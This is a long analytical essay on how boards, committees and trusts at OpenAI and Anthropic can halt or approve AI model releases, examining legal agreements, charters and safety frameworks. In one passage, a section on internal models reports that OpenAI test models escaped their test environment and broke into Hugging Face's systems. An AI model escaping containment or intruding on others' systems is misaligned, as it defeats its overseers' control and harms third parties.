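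The paragraph also replaces the 2024 announcement's "delay" with "halting" and sets no condition for ending the halt. It doesn't mention the full board, which shared the power in 2024, so on its face the committee can act alone. The word "has" implies that the committee already had this authority. The written consent may have gone further than the announcement, or OpenAI may have thought of a halt as a long delay. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed existing powers, which fits either explanation.

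Some press descriptions still overstate the committee's power. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* credits the committee with "final authority" over the release of new models. The committee can hold a model back, but nothing in the memorandum allows it to order a release that management doesn't want, or prevents the board that wrote its mandate from changing it.

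It is also unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval first. An "approval right" suggests that nothing goes ahead until the committee agrees, while a power to "require" a halt suggests that releases go ahead unless the committee steps in. The committee could well have both powers, approving major models and intervening on the rest. The answer is presumably in the contract.

### Paragraph 10: what the chair gets to know

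Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the PBC. He can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any additional information they get about AI safety and security.

This is an advantage over a committee that relies on occasional briefings. But the chair's entitlement depends on what the PBC's directors receive. If management does not tell the board about a failed test, paragraph 10 gives the chair no right to hear about it.

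Paragraph 13 gives the committee another way to get information. The PBC must provide the nonprofit, free of charge, with the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs for its mission, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could use this to obtain its own analysts. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation may have such staff without having announced them, but it has publicised its hires for grantmaking.

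Paragraph 10 restricts only the chair. The memorandum does not fix the committee's size or bar executives from the other seats. It requires the PBC's audit, pay and nominating committees to consist solely of independent directors, but not the safety committee. The memorandum would therefore allow the board to put Altman back on the committee, or to replace Kolter, whom paragraph 10 names as chair only as of the restructuring's closing.

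### Paragraphs 11 and 19: notice without consent

Paragraph 11 requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority. It does not specify how many days' notice, and it does not require the Attorney General to agree to the change.

Paragraph 19 sets a stricter rule for some changes. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, or the relocation of either headquarters outside California. For these changes, the Attorney General can hire experts to review material transactions at the nonprofit's expense. The list does not include changes to the committee's authority, so OpenAI could apparently reduce the committee's powers the day after sending a letter.

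The rule for the contract is even looser. Paragraph 9 requires the parties to provide material amendments "promptly", which could mean after signing them.

OpenAI agreed in the memorandum that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's written consent, so abolishing the power outright would look like a breach. But the next sentence, which covers notice, implies that the committee's authority may change. A board that wanted a weaker committee would probably do better to narrow its powers, for instance by defining "release" strictly, than to abolish them.

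The PBC cannot do this alone, because the nonprofit is also a party to the contract. The weak point is the nonprofit's board, which appoints the committee and wrote its mandate. Most of the board's members are also directors of the PBC.

### Delaware's version

Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI made commitments she required as a condition. The official summary is the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table combines this summary with paragraph numbers and quotations from Not For Private Gain.

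| Subject | California | Delaware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety matters | Paragraph 8 | Paragraph 6 | Almost identical wording |
| Committee belongs to the nonprofit; approval right | Paragraph 9 | Paragraph 7 | The official summary leaves out the approval right |
| Chair observes the PBC's board | Paragraph 10 | Paragraph 8 | None apparent |
| Power to halt a release | Paragraph 11 | Paragraph 9 | None apparent |
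| Second director on the nonprofit's board only | Paragraph 14: "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair | Paragraph 12: at least two directors, counting the chair, in the summary's words | California's "current" may exclude newcomers |
| 21 days' notice | Paragraph 19 | Paragraph 17 | Only California covers a move of headquarters |

Delaware and California evidently negotiated together, and their texts seem to match on the committee's power to halt. Delaware's summary calls the committee "a critical decision maker", which is warmer than any phrase in the California memorandum but adds no power.

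The summary does not mention the approval right, but the deal seems to include it, since Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 7 of the Statement for that right.

### What OpenAI has not published

Several papers and definitions that decide how far the committee's power goes are missing from the public record:

- The written consent of 15 September 2024. It is the source of the committee's original powers, and the memorandum quotes one phrase of it.
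- The contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. It should show what the committee approves, when, and what happens if the PBC ignores it.
- The services agreement under paragraph 13, which determines what help the committee can demand.
- The meaning of "safety and security". The phrase sets the limits of both the mission-only rule and the approval right, and the memorandum does not define it. A cyberattack by a model is surely included. A contract with the military, or a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers, could fall on either side.
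- Whether the power to halt extends to training and to use inside the company.

None of this seems to have been made public since. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release the written consent, and the coalition was still asking in September 2026. By then, the coalition said, OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in place. The coalition wants OpenAI to include the relevant language in the PBC's first annual report on its mission, which the memorandum requires.

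OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of these papers private, since a services agreement could reveal commercial or security details. Publishing the sentence that defines the committee's approval right seems less likely to cause harm. The California Attorney General should already have a copy of the contract, because paragraph 9 entitles the office to one. A journalist could request it from the office, though the office may have grounds to refuse.

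### One group of people, two boards

When the restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. In July 2026 the Foundation appointed two people to both boards: David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. In September it added Paul Christiano to its own board and the safety committee.

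| After the change of | Foundation directors | Also directors of the PBC | Share on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 82% |

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that Christiano is joining the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC, which would change the last row to ten out of eleven. According to the Foundation's announcement, however, he is a director only of the Foundation. Like Kolter, he is an observer on the PBC's board, so he hears its discussions but cannot vote.

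From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has worked on testing advanced models for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to a note under the announcement, he will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. That is his title at the government center, so the note probably means he will recuse himself from such work there, not from the committee's reviews.

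Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He describes the committee's role as overseeing risk management and hopes to contribute expertise. Because the committee depends on management for its facts, a member who can read test reports critically is very useful.

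Whether Christiano's appointment satisfies paragraph 14 depends on what "current" means. The paragraph gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have "at least one current NFP director", besides the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the time of signing, one of the seven who sat on both boards in 2025 has to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* supports that reading by promising that a second Foundation director will "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. If "current" means serving when the deadline arrives, Christiano qualifies. He also fits Delaware's summary, which calls for two such directors without specifying when they joined. The Foundation's announcement links his appointment to the commitments made to the attorneys general but doesn't claim that it fulfils this one.

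The balance is closer on the committee than on the board. If all four members from 2024 are still there, Christiano is the fifth. Two of the five, Kolter and Christiano, serve only the Foundation, and the other three serve both organisations. Under Delaware's default voting rules, Kolter and Christiano could carry a vote at a meeting of three members, but they would need one more vote if all five attended. The written consent may set different rules.

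OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". This argument has some merit. Directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early, and a wholly separate board might know too little to object.

Critics see divided loyalty in the committee's relationship to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at the company, argued in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that the committee needs more independence. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told the same outlet that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, but that much would depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI.

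Paragraph 8 removes part of the conflict for directors who sit on both boards. On safety questions, they must consider only the mission in both roles. The conflict returns when they have to decide whether something is a safety question, because on other questions the PBC's directors must also weigh the stockholders' interests. They can therefore change which duty applies by classifying a question differently.

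Directors' personal interests remain as well. According to *Not For Private Gain*, six of the ten directors who served before Christiano's appointment had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, sits on the safety committee, and his company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. OpenAI considers every director it lists in *Our structure* independent except Altman. The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

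Shareholders can also put some pressure on these directors. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the PBC's shareholders can remove a PBC director, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation, which holds 26%, voted against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to support it, assuming one vote per share. Such a removal is unlikely, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

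### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model it does not plan to sell, and several hundred of its engineers use it to write code and run experiments. The committee sees a worrying test result and wants the model switched off. Management answers that this is research, and that the committee has power only over releases.

Models can do damage before anyone releases them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain notes that the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

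Paragraph 11 is the clause that best supports management's position. The strongest measure in it is "halting the release", and in ordinary English a company releases a product to people outside it. The mention of thresholds that "would otherwise permit release" supports the same interpretation. On this reading, the parties were thinking about launches and said nothing about tools for staff.

The committee would answer that it can require "mitigation measures", and that halting a release is only the most severe example. Switching off an internal tool reduces the risk, so it is a mitigation measure, and arguably a milder one than withholding a finished product from paying customers. Management could reply that "up to and including" makes halting a release the most severe measure allowed, and that closing down research is more severe. An engineer who loses her main tool, or a research director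 who loses three months, would probably not consider the measure mild.

The committee has a stronger case under paragraph 9, which covers "model development and deployment". Calling the work research hardly takes it outside "development". The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also help the committee, because they separate research, internal deployment and external deployment. Several hundred engineers using a model every day looks like internal deployment, whatever management calls it. However, these headings are from a web page and don't define the terms in a contract.

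But paragraph 9 also has weaknesses. It gives the committee oversight of "processes and practices", so management could argue that the committee can demand better rules for internal models in general but can't shut down this one. The approval right is stronger, but it depends on what was "current practice" before the restructuring. If the committee had only reviewed major releases, management would say that internal tools were not part of that practice.

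Paragraph 8 limits the directors' reasons for refusing. On a safety issue, the PBC's board may not reject the committee's demand on the ground that switching off the model would cost money. It may reject the demand on the ground that the research itself serves the mission, for example because the engineers are using the model to build better safeguards. The paragraph covers the committee's "actions and decisions", not just those about releases, which suggests that the drafters expected the committee to have a broad role. However, it governs only the reasons for a decision and does not grant the power to make one.

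The committee also has to find out about the model. A launch has a date and produces test results, but an internal tool can spread from team to team without anyone being required to inform the board at any point. Kolter's right to see the PBC directors' papers doesn't help if the directors haven't heard about the model either.

The published documents give the committee a good claim to review the model and demand safeguards, and an arguable claim to switch it off. They also give management enough support to keep the model running while lawyers argue over the committee's authority. That delay might defeat the purpose of switching it off, since the danger would be present from the first day of use.

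The committee could avoid the argument by going to the PBC's board, which, like any board, can give the chief executive an order. The nine people who sit on both boards seem to make up that entire board, so the committee would need five of their votes, and three of the nine are probably its own members. Such a dispute may well end this way, but the committee would then have won by persuading fellow directors, not by using a right of its own.

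If the unpublished contract defines "deployment" to include use by OpenAI's own staff and makes deployment conditional on the committee's approval, management's objection fails and the committee doesn't need to persuade the board. If the contract refers only to "release" without defining it, the committee needs those five votes from a nine-member board that includes the chief executive.

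## Reading the documents behind Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but it has no right to approve, delay or halt a model. When Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the trust held a single share that elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's committee, which can order a halt itself, Anthropic's trustees have to find directors who will order one.

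### From a share to a release

When it closed a fundraising round in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create a new class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the trust. The stock has almost no financial value, but it carries the right to elect and remove directors. The number of directors the trust could elect would grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised, until it reached a majority of the board.

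In a trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms require. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, such as someone's children. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, as its designers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023). Its purpose, like the company's, is to combine the pursuit of profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Trustees would therefore find it hard to justify ignoring profit altogether.

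The trust has places for five voting trustees. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in July 2026, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company, take no share of its profits, and are paid only for their time and service. The company chose the first five. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones for one-year terms, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive, who have no vote in the choice.

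These rules remove a trustee's financial reason to favour a release, but they don't fully separate trustees from the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and stepped down later that year to join the company. Neither Anthropic's 2023 account nor its lawyers' account mentions a waiting period before a trustee can take a job at the company.

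According to Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, the trustees also have an agreement with the company that lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. On paper, this right is broader than that of the chair of OpenAI's committee, whose access largely follows what the company's directors receive. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and a request made after launch is of limited use.

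The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions that could materially change the company. One clause required five days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes. The lawyers' description seems to fit mergers and reorganisations better than product launches, so the trustees probably cannot count on formal notice of a new model.

Anthropic said openly in 2023 that it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" and did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

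### How many seats, and who sits in them

The trust gained the right to elect directors faster than it used that right. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and described it in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The trust was to gain its third seat, a majority of a five-member board, on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The fundraising date came first, and the trust's right to a majority took effect in November 2024.

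| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| Early 2026 | A majority | Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | Hastings, Liddell, Vas Narasimhan |

The trust was supposed to elect its first director in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps until May 2024. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the trust noticed that Kreps seemed to have replaced a departing director, Luke Muehlhauser, so the board still had four members instead of the promised five. One of them replied that the trust had always been meant to fill Muehlhauser's seat eventually, and saw nothing suspicious in Muehlhauser's departure.

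In early 2026 the board had six members, listed in Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment. The trust had chosen three of them: Kreps, Netflix co-founder Hastings, and former White House official Liddell. Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined later, and Kreps left. If Narasimhan joined before Kreps left, the trust's directors held four of the seven seats for a while.

The trust's directors no longer held a majority by 7 October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, set out who elects whom. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected three directors and left its fourth seat vacant. This split the board three to three, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.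 If the two groups had voted against each other, the trust's directors would have lost to the chief executive, the person the trust might most want to overrule, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority.

Filling the vacancy would solve this, though perhaps only partly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others, so the trust may be less free to choose than the number four would suggest.

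The trust has also had trouble keeping its seats filled. Its first members were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's safety committee in 2026. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. According to Stein-Perlman, the trust had replaced neither by June 2024.

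Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Shah still chairs the trust. These trustees know how large institutions go wrong, but Christiano, who had worked most directly on AI alignment, has left. The trust looks to thezvi like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, and it means the trustees would need technical help to challenge test results.

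### Three ways to change the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment in 2023 and wanted to be able to correct it. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the trust and the company all use the same amendment procedures for material changes:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This route was open only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority, which happened in November 2024.
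- A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers describe the last route as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. Both they and Anthropic said the required supermajority would grow over time, but neither gave a figure. The figures are in the 2024 charter, which required stockholders to meet either of two tests to change the provisions on Class T stock. Both tests became harder in November 2025.

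| Test | Whose votes | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class by class (all three needed) | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock, from an early funding round | Majority | 50% |
| | Other voting preferred stock, from later investors | Majority | 75% |
| All votes together | All voting stock except Class T | 75% | 85% |

The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve, which means four directors on a five-member board. Once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have had to vote to weaken the trust.

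Meeting these tests may not have been enough. Stein-Perlman was puzzled by another clause, which seemed to protect the trust for as long as the Class T stock existed. Two years later, loops read an amended version of the charter and found no provision that lets other stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several classes. If the failsafe still existed, loops concluded, it had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' statement that all the documents share one procedure, and only the text of the agreement could settle the question.

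### Which coalitions could have reached the thresholds

Suppose stockholders, excluding Class T, have 100 votes. The founders have 10, other employees 20, Series A investors 10 and later investors 60. These holdings are invented because the public record doesn't show who held which voting shares before the listing. The founders' 10 votes roughly match their economic stake, which Reuters put at about 10% in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

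The founders' own shares determine how many of them must agree. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each of the seven, so each has about a seventh of the total. Any four had a majority, which was enough until November 2025. The later threshold of 75% takes six, because five have only about 71%. (This assumes that the founders held similar proportions earlier, and that the charter counted the same seven people as founders.)

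| Coalition | Votes | Passes class by class? | Passes the 85% test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every investor | 70 | No, founders missing | No |
| Six founders, half of Series A, three-quarters of later investors | 58.6 | Yes | No |
| Every investor and three-quarters of employees' votes | 85 | No, founders missing | Yes |
| Every founder and every employee | 30 | No, investors missing | No |

A coalition with fewer than 59 votes can pass the class-by-class test, well short of the 85% that the other test requires. But two founders can block the class-by-class test by refusing. To succeed without the founders, investors need nearly everyone else, including most of the employees' votes.

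A large investor could also protect the trust simply by not voting. An investor with 16 of the later investors' 60 votes would hold more than a quarter of its class's votes and more than 15% of all votes, so neither test could be met without its support. Concentrated ownership therefore makes a supermajority easier both to assemble and to block.

### What the stock offering changed

Anthropic disclosed a different arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The table is based on the description in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and on thezvi's account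 of where Amazon and Google fit.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | General matters, one vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

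Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that the founders' company decides by majority, so any four of the seven founders can direct its vote. By the Reuters figure, those four together own roughly 6% of Anthropic but control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors can't outvote the founders on those seats or the trust on the other four.

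Taking over the trust's seats works differently. On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Founders and employees together failed both tests in the invented company above, but they are the main coalition to consider at the listed company.

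This greatly reduces the risk that profit-seeking investors will dismantle the trust. But it leaves the trust exposed to the people who run the company, whom a safety board most needs to be able to check. Anthropic would presumably answer that these people are the trust's best guardians. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Employees who have pledged shares to charity may also have less reason than most stockholders to put profit first, though the charity still gets more if the share price rises.

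The founders' control can end if enough of them leave. If fewer than three remain at the company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E stock without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would still choose most of the board, and the coalition that can now overrule it would lose its special votes. Five of the seven founders would have to leave first, and the stock would be cancelled at least 540 days after the fifth departure.

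The filing also covers what happens if the trust loses its stock. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, even if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share. Directors would therefore keep their duty to weigh the public benefit, but the trust would no longer be there as an outside body to choose them.

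### The argument that the trust is powerless

Before he had seen the charter, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. A supermajority of stockholders could rewrite the trust, and perhaps Amazon and Google held enough shares to make that easy. Some stockholders could also "enforce" the trust, which sounded to him like a way to control it. He added that stockholders might never need to use these powers, because trustees afraid of losing their position would avoid provoking them.

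He took the secrecy as evidence that the terms were weak, since he could think of no other good reason to withhold them. One reader suggested the opposite, that the trustees' powers were strong and might have alarmed investors after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* gives this some support. Investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at his company, and he told them that it could not. His answer would reassure an investor, but might not reassure anyone relying on the trust to get a chief executive removed in an emergency.

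Other readers objected to the word "powerless". One proposed using it only if investors could easily stop the trust from overriding their financial interests, for example by a simple majority vote, and saw less than a 5% chance that they could. Another commenter asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman. The reply was that the board had a real power but lost one particular fight. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trust's defenders pointed to its formal authority while the sceptics doubted its real authority, and both could be right.

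Later disclosures addressed some of these complaints. The enforcement clause has an ordinary explanation. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for breaking its terms, as they could in a normal trust, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement give someone else the power to enforce it. Stein-Perlman reported in June 2024 that an independent person had told him the clause mattered only if the trust broke its own rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it. It remains unclear whether stockholders who can enforce the trust can also dissolve it.

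He also softened his view of the voting thresholds, tentatively calling them "super reasonable" after looking into who held the shares. The listing has since replaced the class structure those thresholds depended on. It has also largely resolved his worry about Amazon and Google, because the stock set aside for them carries no general vote.

His complaint about the trust agreement has held up much better. More than two years later, loops was still guessing at its contents. The charter is easier to check, since anyone can request it from Delaware, and Willison (2026) points to the copies that Stein-Perlman put online. Readers looking for the agreement can check the list of exhibits to the registration statement, where companies file their charters and important contracts. The clauses that matter cover amendment, dissolution, and what the trustees must discuss with the company before they act.

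The trust can fill most of the seats on Anthropic's board, whatever public investors think of its choices, so "powerless" is too strong a word for it. But it has never been the independent check that a headline about "control of the board" suggests. In October 2026 it was still one director short of a majority, and the founders and employees can apparently overrule it.

### A release the trustees oppose

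Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in ten days. The trustees think the safety tests were inadequate, but all seven directors support the release. The trust chose four of those directors, and the board has no vacant seats.

The trustees would probably start by talking to the directors. A director the trust can remove has a reason to listen, and she may want to hear the objection anyway. Most disagreements presumably end there, and outsiders would never see them. If the directors don't change their minds, the trustees can remove the four they elected.

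Removing the four directors would not by itself stop the release. The three who remain support it. They would fall short of Delaware's default quorum for a seven-member board, but management may not need a new board decision to go ahead. The trustees therefore need four replacements ready on the day of the removal, and all four must vote against the release to defeat it four to three.

The trustees can pick directors whose views they know, but they can't instruct them, so each new director would have to study the evidence and decide for herself. If one concluded that the tests were good enough, she would be right to vote for the release, and that single vote would decide the matter.

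The times below are illustrative estimates.

| Step | If everything is ready | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Get the test results from the company | 2 days | 3 weeks |
| Agree among the trustees to act | 2 days | 2 weeks |
| Find four willing directors | 3 days | 6 months |
| Consult the company where required, then remove and elect | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Hold a board meeting and instruct the chief executive | 2 days | 1 week |
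| Total | 10 days | About 8 months |

In the fast case, the order arrives on release day, but only if the trustees already have four candidates waiting. The record doesn't suggest that they would. The trust's first director arrived more than half a year behind schedule, and the trust had a vacancy just before the company went public. In the slow case, customers would have been using the model for most of the year by the time the new directors were deciding whether to withdraw it.

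The founders could still ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust, and threatening to do so might be enough to make the trustees hesitate. Waiting for the trustees' one-year terms to expire would help management less, since the trustees choose their own successors.

If the trustees couldn't stop the release, they could still resign and explain why in public, as far as their confidentiality duties allowed. This might embarrass the company and alert regulators. Resigning would also leave the trust short of members when it had work to do.

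The trustees would do better to act before a disputed release comes up. They could elect directors who favour a standing rule that certain models may not be released without approval from the board or one of its committees. The board already has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Both hold seats that the trust fills. If the board gave that committee an approval right, two directors chosen by the trust could quickly hold back a model.

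## Tracing who decides on a release inside the company

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. A staff group advises on the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee can review it. Most other large developers also leave the decision to executives. Each developer sets out its rules in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

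Few frameworks set out the whole chain of decision-making in one place. A reader can reconstruct it by noting who gathers the evidence, who recommends, who decides, who may reverse the decision, and who is only informed. The reader can then ask, for each person or group, whether the release would go ahead if they alone objected, and whether it would go ahead if they never responded. They have an approval right if the release can't proceed without their response. Otherwise, they have at most a right to intervene, which they can use only if they hear about the release in time.

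### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on very large harms, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the latest, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was working on a replacement.

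Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and put the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" means that it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. If the automated results leave doubt, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model.

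A model that reaches High also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI wants these suggestions to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. A model that the framework doesn't cover never enters the decision chain.

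The group only advises on the release itself. Under Appendix B of the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or his designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who settles the group's decisions. The group is therefore a management council, and a chair who objected to too many launches might not be reappointed.

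A chief executive who ignored a written warning from the group would still have to expect some employees to find out. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

### Where the board committee comes in

Appendix B gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and demand reports, but it gives "the Board" the power to reverse decisions. It doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. The agreements with the attorneys general go further by letting the committee itself require a halt.

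| Who | If they object | If they never respond |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Leadership can overrule them | Leadership can decide without them |
| Chief executive or designee | No release | No release |
| Safety and Security Committee | They can require a halt | The release goes ahead, unless the unpublished contract requires their approval |
| The board | They can reverse the decision | The decision stands |
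| Other employees | They can raise a concern | The decision stands |

Only the chief executive's approval is clearly required for a release. The committee can halt a release, but it can do so before launch only if it knows the launch is coming. OpenAI said in 2024 that management would brief the committee on major releases, but Appendix B sets no deadline for those briefings.

OpenAI wrote the framework before its restructuring, so it is also no longer clear which board can reverse a decision. "The Board" could mean the Foundation's board, to which the committee belongs, or the PBC's board, which gives the chief executive orders. Nine people sit on both boards, so the ambiguity would matter only in a serious dispute, when a chief executive's lawyers would be most likely to raise it.

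Changes to the framework follow the same chain. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2024 statement that the board committee would approve its safety framework. The committee may still do so under some unpublished rule. If it does not, the executive who has to meet the framework's requirements can also rewrite them, and the committee would have to notice and object to stop the change.

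OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The framework requires no special approval for this step, so the decision presumably also falls to the chief executive.

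### Safety staff under a research executive

In July 2026, OpenAI changed who manages the safety teams at the start of the chain. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported on 12 July that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving the company. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relays reporting by *Wired*, names Saachi Jain as his interim replacement. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

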